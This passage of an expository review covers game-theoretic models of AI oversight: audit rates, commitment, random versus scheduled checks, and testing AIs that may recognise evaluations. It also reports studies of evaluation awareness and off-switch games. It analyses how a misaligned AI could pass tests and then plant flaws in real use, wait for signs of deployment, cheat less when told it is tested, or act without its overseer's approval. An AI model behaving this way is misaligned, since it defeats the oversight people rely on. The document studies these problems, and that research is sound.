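The auditor earns *r*_catch for catching misconduct, pays *r*_audit for each audit, and pays *r*_fp on top if the solver turns out to have complied. Ω is what the solver gains from misconduct, and *r*_A − *r*_M is the reward it forfeits if the auditor catches it. With values of 5, 1 and 0 for the auditor, and 2 and 8 for the solver, the formulas give 4/5 and 1/4, as in the coding example. (The solver forfeits 8 because it keeps its gain of 2 and ends up with −6.)

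In equilibrium, the solver's payoffs don't affect how often it misbehaves. If the agent in the coding example loses 18 when caught, instead of 6, the overseer's checking rate falls from 1/4 to 1/10, but the agent still misbehaves one time in five and the overseer still loses 1. To reduce misconduct, she has to make checking more attractive to herself. If each check reduces her payoff by only 0.5, the agent misbehaves one time in ten and her loss falls to 0.5.

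When the principal can commit to a checking rate, she does benefit from a harsher penalty. If the agent loses 18 when caught, she can commit to checking just over 10% of the time and lose about 0.1. Das and colleagues prove that in their model, where the principal commits, higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt her.

Agarwal and colleagues add that AI models in training may not settle at the equilibrium. When the solver complies, the auditor learns to check less. The solver then learns to misbehave more, which makes checking worthwhile again. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training. In their experiment, the solver wrote code or declined to, and the auditor tried to write a test that the code would fail. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards as training went on. The share of samples in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, while with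 fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%.

On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the solver trained this way again submitted the least wrong code, but it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks than one trained with a simple fixed reward. Agarwal and colleagues used a small 7-billion-parameter model and trained each version only once. The experiment gives some evidence for adjusting rewards during training, but it doesn't test whether the equilibrium formulas predict how often models check or misbehave.

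### The temptation to skip

Hidden random checks on 26% of tasks make the agent comply, which gives the overseer a reason to stop checking, since each check then adds 1 to her loss and prevents nothing. If she secretly skipped them all, her loss would fall from 0.26 to 0 per task. But an agent that expects her to do this will misbehave, which returns them to the equilibrium without commitment, where she loses 1. Being able to commit therefore reduces her loss by about 0.75 per task.

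Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, works out the best contract for a principal who cannot commit to auditing. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit, so she has to accept some noncompliance. In the checking game, for example, if the agent misbehaved only one time in ten, a check would cost the overseer 1 and save her only 0.5 on average, so she would stop checking.

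Khalil also finds that a principal who can't commit to an audit policy audits more often than one who can. In the checking game, the two rates are almost the same because the payoffs are fixed. Khalil's principal can also adjust the contract, and she asks a high-cost agent to produce more than she would if she could see the agent's costs.

One solution is to have somebody else do the checking. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can't commit to a policy for auditing tax returns. By putting a manager in charge of audits and paying the manager according to totals that everyone can see, the government can do as well as if it could commit. For the coding agent, the overseer might hire a reviewer who gets paid only after checking 26 of every 100 tasks. The reviewer would then have a reason to keep checking even if the agent never misbehaved.

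Another solution limits what the principal learns before she decides whether to audit. In *Mediated audits*, the agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random from a set that depends on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report. When she can't commit to how often she will audit, using a mediator generally works better than letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts, because the mediator can control how much the choice of contract tells her.

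### Seeing the rule through noise

The overseer could also commit by handing the checks to a program that she can't change later. But the agent still has to find out what the program does, possibly from imperfect evidence. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the second player sees can destroy the first player's advantage.

Conitzer's game of Up and Down shows how this can happen. The leader gets 2 if the follower sees her play Down, but only 1 if he can't see her move. Suppose he sees her move correctly 99% of the time. If he is certain that she will play Down and then sees Up, he will assume he saw wrong and play Right anyway. She can then play Up and get 3, so there is no equilibrium in which she always plays Down. In the only equilibrium without randomising, she plays Up, he plays Left and each gets 1, just as if he couldn't see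 her move.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. They proved that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with randomising whose outcome is close to the one without noise. In Conitzer's game, the leader plays Down 99% of the time and Up 1%. When the follower sees Up, it is equally likely to be a real move or an error, so he is willing to randomise, and he plays Right about 49% of the time. When he sees Down, he always plays Right. The leader averages 1.99, almost the full 2.

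Later work mostly favours the reply. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, except in games with special payoffs, small noise leaves at least one of the original equilibrium outcomes nearly intact. The laboratory experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied the quality of the second player's signal in a game like Bagwell's and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. But Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, when the follower faces a small cost to see the leader's move, the payoffs are the same as when he can't see it at all. A follower who thinks he knows what the leader will do won't pay to look, so the leader can do something else.

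The checking game is more robust. Suppose that the overseer secretly sets her program either to check 26% of tasks or never to check. Never checking saves her 0.26, but she loses 5 if the agent finds out and misbehaves, so a risk of about 5% is enough to deter her. If the agent's evidence about the program is right 99% of the time, then in equilibrium she chooses the 26% setting more than 99.9% of the time, and when the evidence suggests that she hasn't, the agent misbehaves about 5% of the time. If the agent can learn the setting exactly, but looking reduces its payoff by 0.01, it looks about 5% of the time. In both cases she loses only about 0.26.

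A different risk of showing the agent the program is that the agent may also find out which tasks the program has picked. The overseer can avoid this by having the program make each random draw after the agent has acted but before the work is used. The agent can then know the whole rule without being able to tell, when it acts, whether its work will be checked.

### Random or scheduled

If the overseer checks exactly every fourth task, each check covers only that task, and the agent can count, the agent will misbehave on the other three. The overseer then loses (1 + 3 × 5)/4 = 4 per task on average, compared with 0.26 for random checks. If each check also covers a log of the previous three tasks, and the agent loses 6 for each faked result in it, the agent will comply on all four. The overseer then loses 0.25 per task, so the schedule works as well as random checks.

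Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a case in between. A firm's quality is either high or low and changes from time to time, and the firm can make high quality more likely through hidden effort. The firm profits from a good reputation. A regulator commits to an inspection policy at the start, and each inspection reveals the firm's current quality to the public.

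If the regulator mainly wants the firm to make an effort, inspections should be random, with the same chance at every moment. Under a fixed schedule, the firm has little reason to try just after an inspection and a strong reason just before the next. The regulator would have to inspect often enough to motivate the firm when its incentive is weakest, which would make the incentive stronger than necessary the rest of the time.

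If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, scheduled inspections are better, because a second inspection soon after the first would reveal little. When both aims matter, the best policy gives each firm a break after its inspection. When the break ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times. Varas and colleagues note that restaurant hygiene inspections are usually random, while aircraft safety inspections are usually scheduled.

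The best timing also depends on how misconduct affects the length of a job. Suppose an inspection reveals any past misconduct and ends the agent's job. The overseer can inspect in month 2, or toss a coin to choose between month 1 and month 3.

- An agent keeps a server running. If it neglects the work, there is a 50% chance each month that the server fails and the job ends anyway. An inspection in month 2 catches a neglectful agent only if the server has lasted that long, which has a probability of 25%. With the coin toss, the probability is the average of 50% and 12.5%, or about 31%. Random timing is the stronger deterrent.
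- An agent looks for a solution to a research problem. If it works honestly, it has a 50% chance each month of finding one and finishing the job. If it doesn't, the job continues until the inspection, which is certain to catch it. The overseer has to inspect an honest agent only if it hasn't finished, with a probability of 25% in month 2 and about 31% with the coin toss. Scheduled timing is cheaper.

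Schedules have another advantage when the overseer can't commit to checking, because the agent notices if she skips a scheduled check but not if she skips a random one. In Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* (2021), an agent can report its own lapses, and the principal can verify compliance only through costly inspections. In the equilibria that are best for the principal, she gets the highest possible compliance by scheduling inspections and suspending them while the agent admits to a lapse.

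The same choice arises when outsiders inspect the companies that develop AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer who knows the date of a review can choose which documents to show and influence how staff behave. It notes that unannounced inspections are standard for nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. It also considers reviews triggered by a significant change in risk. These would suit an evaluator who mainly wants information, since there is less new to learn about a model that hasn't changed since its last review. But the developer would have to report the change, and might not agree that it calls for a review.

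## Tests the AI cannot tell from real use

The checks in the coding game catch misconduct in real work. An overseer can also test an AI before she uses it, on tasks where misconduct would do no harm. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study what such tests achieve when the AI may be working against her. What the tests achieve depends mostly on whether the AI can tell that a task is a test.

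The overseer decides only how many tests to run and whether to deploy the AI, which means giving it the real task. She can't pay the AI, punish it or block any of its actions. The AI is misaligned with probability π, and otherwise it is aligned and shares her payoff. Only the AI knows which it is. In each task it can take a good action or a bad one, such as writing sound code or planting a security hole if it is a coding agent. Payoffs depend only on what happens in real use.

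| | Overseer and aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good action in real use | *G* | −1 |
| Bad action in real use | −1 | *R* |
| The overseer doesn't deploy the AI | 0 | 0 |

*G* and *R* are both positive. The −1 in the last column means that a misaligned AI would rather stay unused than do what the overseer wants. Chen and colleagues chose this as a worst case.

The overseer moves first by setting the number of tests, *N*, and a rule for which results lead to deployment. The AI then takes the tests, and she applies the rule. If she deploys the AI, it does the real task.

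An overseer cannot learn whether an AI is aligned from tests the AI can recognise, because aligned and misaligned AIs both take the good action in every test in order to be deployed. An overseer who started out thinking the two equally likely still thinks so after 1,000 perfect results. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a misaligned AI that misbehaves on a random 1% of tasks, whether or not they are tests. After 1,000 perfect results, the same overseer would put the chance that the AI is of this kind below 1 in 20,000. They compare an AI that recognises tests to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions only then.

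### Screening and disciplining

Suppose instead that tests look exactly like the real task, and that the AI remembers nothing from one task to the next, which game theorists call imperfect recall. The AI may know the overseer's whole plan, including *N*, but not where in the plan it is. It therefore has to take the good action with the same probability *p* every time.

Let the overseer deploy the AI only if every test goes well. A misaligned AI passes all *N* tests with probability *p*ᴺ. In real use it then gets *R* with probability 1 − *p* and −1 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is

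*p*ᴺ[*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*]

A higher *p* makes deployment more likely but less valuable to the AI. Setting the derivative to zero gives *N*[*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*] = (*R* + 1)*p*, and so

*p* = *NR* / [(*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)]

which is the formula in Chen and colleagues' proof. The table shows the results when *R* and *G* are both 1 and half of all AIs are misaligned.

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned AI takes the good action | Chance that it passes every test | Overseer's expected payoff |
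|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 5.3% | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.04% | Just under 0.5 |

An overseer who could see each AI's type would get 0.5, so even one test gives her most of that. Testing helps in two ways. A misaligned AI sometimes reveals itself by taking the bad action in a test, because the task might be its one real opportunity. Chen and colleagues call this screening. A misaligned AI that passes also sometimes takes the good action in real use, because it can't be sure that the tests are over. They call this disciplining.

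With more tests, a misaligned AI takes the good action in each one with a higher probability *p*, but *p* never exceeds *R*/(*R* + 1), because above that the AI would lose by being deployed. Its chance of passing every test therefore shrinks towards zero, though more slowly when it has more to gain. If *R* is 9, it takes the good action 82% of the time with ten tests and passes all ten 13% of the time. With 100 tests, it passes them all about once in 100,000 attempts.

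### When a misaligned AI is worth using

If good work is valuable enough, the overseer may prefer to keep a misaligned AI and discipline it. For example, if *G* is 3 and *R* is still 1, she gains on average from any AI that takes the good action more than a quarter of the time. A misaligned AI will take it up to half of the time to be deployed.

She can exploit this by running many tests and deploying the AI if at least a set share of them, just under half, go well. With so many tests, an AI's results closely match its real probability of taking the good action. A misaligned AI will therefore set that probability slightly above her threshold and almost always pass. In real use, such an AI is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 to her. If half of all AIs are misaligned, she averages 2, compared with 1.5 if she could identify and reject every misaligned AI.

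This lenient rule requires the overseer to commit to it, because once a misaligned AI takes the good action half of the time, she gains by deploying it whatever the test results were. But an AI that expected her to ignore the results would always take the bad action. Without commitment, a misaligned AI takes the good action a quarter of the time, so she neither gains nor loses by deploying it, and her average payoff falls back to 1.5. With these payoffs, she needs only one test to reach that average.

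The overseer does not need to commit in advance to the strict rule from the first example. Failing a test shows that an AI is misaligned, and when *G* is 1, she expects to lose by deploying it, so she already wants to reject it.

### A random number of tests

The overseer could leave the AI's memory alone and hide only how many tests there will be. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 9, each equally likely, and deploys the AI after that many tests if all have gone well. With *R* equal to 1, a misaligned AI that misbehaves on the first task has a 10% chance of doing so in real use, for an expected gain of 0.1. If it waits for the second task, its expected gain is zero, because the 10% chance of gaining 1 on that task is offset by the 10% chance of having lost 1 on the first. So it misbehaves on the first task, which has a 90% chance of being a test.

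When she draws a zero, she has to deploy an AI she knows nothing about. If *G* is 1 and she thinks the AI is misaligned with probability 0.6, she expects to lose 0.2 by deploying it, and would rather break the rule and run a test. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, a random number of tests doesn't help her. By the last task that could be real, an AI with its memory intact knows it is not being tested, so a misaligned one is sure to misbehave. Its good results up to then don't reassure her, because a misaligned AI would have produced them too. She therefore won't deploy a suspect AI at that point, so an earlier task becomes the last that could be real, and the same argument applies to it.

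Imperfect recall avoids this problem because the AI cannot count the tasks it has already done.

### What clues do to the result

Tests rarely match real use exactly. Suppose the AI sees a clue in each task, "test" or "real", that is equally likely to be right in tests and in real use. Chen and colleagues' formulas give the chance that a misaligned AI passes every test when *R* is again 1 and the overseer uses the strict rule.

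| The clue is right | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (no information) | 0.04% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 70% | 3.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |

The overseer needs more tests when the AI has better clues, but enough tests still catch nearly every misaligned AI. Chen and colleagues prove this for cases where each clue has at least some minimum chance of appearing in a test. A misaligned AI that never misbehaved would lose by being deployed, so it must misbehave after at least one clue, and with enough tests that clue will appear.

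The result fails if the AI can see something in real use that never appears in a test. Suppose 60% of real tasks contain such a sign, perhaps a payment that the AI can confirm with a real bank, and otherwise the AI sees nothing informative. A misaligned AI passes a single test 62.5% of the time. If there are four or more tests, it always passes all of them, because it does best to behave well until it sees the sign. Adding tests beyond four makes no difference, because the overseer always deploys the AI and it misbehaves in 60% of real tasks. With *R* equal to 1, this happens whenever the sign appears in more than half of real tasks.

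A sign that appears in some tests but never in real use is less of a problem. The AI behaves well when it sees the sign, but it may misbehave in a test without the sign, because that test looks more like real use. Running more tests gives the overseer more chances to catch it.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that used this method to compare six models in a safety test about respecting warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

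These rates can serve as a rough clue in Chen and colleagues' model. If an AI suspects a test in 70% of tests and 15% of real tasks, a misaligned AI with *R* equal to 1 would pass ten tests 5.5% of the time, instead of 0.04%. But this assumes that the AI's suspicions are independent from task to task, and an AI may also have better evidence than its remarks reveal.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open models recognized tests without saying so. They built a measure from each model's internal activity that, given one benchmark prompt and one ordinary prompt, ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers did. The measure may have partly picked up differences in style,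 since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary conversation. A misaligned AI could still use those differences to help it recognize a test.

Asking a model whether a prompt was a test doesn't establish whether it recognised the test while answering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model may recognise the test only when asked.

Recognition rates also vary greatly between tests and models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed awareness of being tested in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds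 that the ability to recognize tests grows with each generation of models, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models mention testing about as often in its simulations of real use as in real use itself, and more often in traditional evaluations. Models might still tell the simulations from real use without mentioning it. Infobae adds that even simulations based on real conversations can be recognizable when the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

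### Whether behaviour changes

Recognising a test matters only if it affects what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A misaligned AI trying to get deployed would respect them more often in the test. Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, and six models are a small sample.

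peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a small experiment in which models cheated less when told they were being tested, which is the direction of change that the theory warns about. The task tempted models to cheat, and some runs began with an extra line identifying it as part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The author calls the results very tentative. The line also revealed that the benchmark measured the agent's behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that as well as to being tested.

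According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' reasoning and found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects from such edits on the answers of open reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

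Developers' own reports leave the size of the problem unclear. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes how the company tested the model. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the card reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readings suggested that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema objects that the card gives almost no information on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier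 model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

A developer might try to make test recognition harmless instead of hiding the test. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, tests would be informative even when the AI recognised them. But the overseer would need other evidence that the training had worked, because a misaligned AI that recognises tests would look just as consistent in all of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes one possible source of evidence. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it may not work on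 models that weren't deliberately trained to react to tests.

### Prompts that change more than observation

Some experiments tell a model whether anyone is watching. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, 2026) did this with three small open reasoning models while another model pressed each one for dangerous information over 15 turns. Other models judged the reasoning and the visible answer separately. They rated both safe in 28.7% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's turns when the prompt said humans were watching, and in 54.4% when it said they weren't. Kasu and colleagues call this an oversight paradox.

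But the two prompts differ in much more than observation. The "watched" prompt also threatens the model with permanent deletion and tells it to be extremely cautious. The "unwatched" prompt says that the model's safety guardrails are off, describes it as susceptible to the other model's arguments and invites it to agree. Any of these differences could have changed the results.

Another pair of prompts in the same study gives a cleaner comparison. Both state that the developers monitor free-tier users but not paid-tier users, and they differ only in the current user's tier. DeepSeek-R1-7B combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer in 53.1% of turns on the monitored tier and 52.7% on the unmonitored one. Its unsafe answers rose from 15.6% to 20.4% without monitoring, but those of the other two models fell, from 37.3% to 34.2% and from 7.8% to 6.0%. With only 30 conversations behind each figure,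 differences of this size could easily be chance. The model conversing with the tested models also told them in every condition that nobody was monitoring them, so some may not have treated their prompts as true.

### Memory between tasks

An AI's memory of a test is much easier to remove than a person's, because the overseer can start every task from the same saved copy of the model. Designers may also want forgetful systems for other reasons. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical AI that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it has learned about everyone else.

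Many useful agents keep notes from one session to the next, so an agent several weeks into a job has a history that a short test lacks. Chen and colleagues suggest running an AI for some time, then pausing it and making many copies from that point, so that all of them remember the same past. A model may also recognise a test it has no memory of taking. Kovařík and colleagues point out that models learn from much of the internet, where descriptions of popular benchmarks are easy to find.

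Chen and colleagues also raise an ethical objection. If some future AI systems have welfare that matters morally, running them repeatedly with altered memories may be wrong, however well it works.

### What the AI wants and what the overseer can judge

Disciplining a misaligned AI is hardest in the worst case, where it would rather stay unused than behave well. If the AI instead gains 1 from the bad action and 0.5 from the good one, a single test is enough to make it take the good action every time, including in real use. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, a coding assistant that gains nothing from either behaving well or being left unused. After 1,000 tests, it has a 37% chance of reaching deployment, where it plants about 10 security holes in 10,000 tasks.

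The model also assumes that the interaction ends when the developer rejects the AI. An AI loses less by failing if it expects the developer to replace it with another that has similar aims, and Chen and colleagues note that such an AI may be harder to discipline. If the developer instead retrains an AI that fails and tests it again, the AI's preferences may change between tests, but the model treats them as fixed.

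The overseer also has to recognise bad actions. A misaligned agent might have a harmful option that looks harmless to her, and would then have no reason to behave well. If an aligned coding agent accidentally leaves a security hole in 1% of tasks, the strict rule lets it through 90% of the time with 10 tests but only 37% with 100. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks, such as long projects, are often the hardest to simulate and judge. *Friend or Foe* (2025) therefore looks for protection that doesn't depend on tests, by choosing how much information and discretion to give an AI so as to limit the harm it could do if misaligned.

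### How the AI reasons about where it is

An AI with imperfect recall must estimate the probability that its current task is real. In the example with one test, a misaligned AI takes the good action a quarter of the time. Every run includes a test, but only a quarter of runs continue to the real task, so one in five of the tasks it faces is real. If it believes this, the good and bad actions each have an expected value of 0.2 to it when it acts, so it has no reason to depart from its plan. If it thought a test and the real task were equally likely, it would always prefer the bad action and would fail the test.

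Philosophers and economists disagree about the right way to form such beliefs, and some methods lead an agent to abandon the plan it would have chosen beforehand. Chen and colleagues assume that the AI avoids this inconsistency. They suggest that a developer might choose a design that has it, since an AI that reasons badly about its situation could be easier to catch.

An AI could also come to behave differently in tests without reasoning about them. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that replicated quickly, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly otherwise.

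## Shared goals and different information: who should decide

Even an AI that has exactly the same goals as its overseer can have a reason to act without her approval, if it has information that she lacks. In the original off-switch game, the AI had no such information, so it lost nothing by waiting for her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when each party sees only part of the situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

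As in the original game, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the overseer's decision. But the overseer now decides without seeing what the AI saw. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the situation and on whether the action goes ahead. Acting at once amounts to disabling the off switch, because the overseer has no chance to use it. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, which is the pair of decision rules, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

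### The File Deletion Game

An overseer wants to delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
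|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the overseer learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

She refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it won't. An AI with legacy code therefore expects a payoff of −0.5 if it asks her and 1 if it runs the code without asking. In the optimal policy pair, the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks her only about modern code, and she answers as before. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

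If either party could tell the other what it had seen, they would run the code only when it was compatible and get (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The remaining loss of 1/4 comes from legacy code that the AI runs on version 2.0.

An overseer who knows the AI's rule can also infer from a question that the code is modern. The inference doesn't change her answers in this game, but in other games the payoff depends on whether she makes it.

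### When one party has nothing to add

Garber and colleagues call a party's observations redundant if they give no further information about the situation to someone who already has the other party's observations. For example, a blurred copy of a report is redundant if the overseer has read the report itself. Their Proposition 4.3 covers both directions:

- If the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits.
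- If the overseer's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits.

To prove the first part, we can replace the AI's blurred copy with a clear one. The overseer then knows exactly what the AI sees and can make any decision it would have made, so it is optimal for the AI to always wait. An AI that always waits doesn't use its copy, so the same two rules do just as well when the copy is blurred. No other pair can do better, because the AI has less information than it had with the clear copy. The second part follows in the same way with the roles reversed.

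An AI can leave the decision to its overseer if it knows no more than she does, even when she is ignorant of much that matters. This extends the result of the original off-switch game, in which, as Garber and colleagues note, the human saw everything. But the second part of the proposition means that an AI that has seen everything its overseer has seen never needs to ask her, even if both are badly informed. The proposition therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who expects AI systems to have more sensors and faster computation than the people in charge of them.

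### A better-informed overseer

Garber and colleagues show that an AI does not always wait for its overseer more often as she learns more, even though it can always wait for an overseer who knows everything it knows. Their example is a variant of the File Deletion Game with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
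| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

First suppose the overseer can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. If it begins with 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it begins with 2, she lets the code run. The AI should then wait with both types of code. With code A, for instance, waiting is worth 3/3 = 1, while acting is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3, or about 0.67. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

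If she can instead see the full version number, she can allow the code on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0. This is right for code B, where it gains 3 and avoids the loss of 5, but wrong for code A on both versions. With code A, the AI's expected payoff is now (−2 + 3)/3, or about 0.33, from waiting, compared with 0.67 from acting. In the optimal policy pair, the AI therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B. The overall expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, while the AI waits half as often as before.

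If the overseer insisted that the AI always wait, she would allow the code on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for an expected payoff of 7/6. That is 1/6 less than the optimum but still more than she got when she knew only the first digit. An AI that always waits is therefore no less useful to her now that she knows more, but one that asks only about code B has become more attractive, because she can give better answers about code B when the AI doesn't also ask about code A.

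### A less-informed AI, and short messages

Keeping information from the AI can also make it wait less. In another of the paper's examples, an AI offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. Its fixes sometimes add new bugs, so they are worth less to an expert than to a novice.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

The programmer knows her own skill and the AI doesn't. If the AI can tell all three bug levels apart, it waits when there are few or some bugs and acts at once when there are many. The fix then goes ahead exactly when it helps, for an expected payoff of 11/6. If the AI can tell only whether there are few bugs, it waits only when there are few. The expected payoff falls to 5/3, and the AI waits in one third of cases instead of two thirds.

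Messages are a safer remedy if they can convey everything the sender has observed. If the AI can tell the overseer all it has seen, she has the information from both sides, and the AI can always wait for her decision. The AI never needs to wait if the overseer can tell it everything she has seen. When messages can convey only part of what the sender knows, they can either increase or decrease how often the AI waits.

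In one example, the AI sees one of three things, two of which are rare. If it can send no message, it always waits, and the expected payoff is 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, it can use them to tell the overseer which of the two rare things it has seen, and act alone when it sees the common one. The payoff rises to 9.75. If each rare observation has a probability of 1%, the AI now waits in only 2% of cases. With a third message it can report everything, and always waiting is optimal again. (With the payoffs as printed, an AI that always waits and uses one message for two of its observations also gets 9.75, but a slightly higher payoff in one cell breaks the tie.)

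Messages from the overseer can instead make the AI wait more often. In another example, without messages, the AI waits 20% of the time and the expected payoff is 1. If the overseer can send the AI a single yes-or-no message, the AI waits 40% of the time and the expected payoff rises to 1.3.

These examples prove that the effects are possible, but Garber and colleagues built them for that purpose and leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Even so, a designer can't assume that informing the overseer or restricting the AI will make the AI defer more.

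### Why the best payoff cannot fall

In all of these examples, giving one party more information also raised the payoff. More information can never lower the payoff of the optimal policy pair, because a party that learns something new can ignore it and follow its old rule. Garber and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), which also gives the converse, that if one arrangement of observations is at least as good as another for all payoffs, it must be more informative.

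In the theorem, one arrangement counts as more informative than another if the two parties could turn the first into the second by each adding noise to their own observations. They may coordinate the noise using a shared source of random numbers, but they may not tell each other what they have seen. Garber and colleagues call this process a coordinated garbling.

An example shows why this restriction matters. Two coins are tossed, and the action is worth 2 if they land differently and −1 if they land the same way. In the first case, the overseer sees one coin and the AI sees the other. Their best strategy is for the AI to act at once if its coin shows heads and otherwise wait for the overseer, who allows the action only if her coin shows heads. They then act whenever the coins differ and also when both show heads, so the expected payoff is (2 + 2 − 1)/4 = 3/4.

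Suppose instead that neither party sees a coin, but the overseer is told whether the coins match. The AI always waits, the overseer allows the action only when the coins differ, and the payoff is 1. Together they do better than before, even though neither sees a coin any more. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because working out whether the coins match requires both observations, and neither party had both.

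The theorem covers the payoff, not how often the AI waits. Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care about waiting even when both parties want the same thing. First, it is useful to know when an AI would avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff in a model may leave out some of what the human wants, so the optimal policy pair in the model may not be the best one for her.

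### An AI that hides things from its overseer

In the off-switch game, the AI's choices don't affect what the overseer sees of the situation, but a real assistant's choices do, for example when it searches the web and returns only a summary. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an AI that shares its overseer's goals would ever hide things from her.

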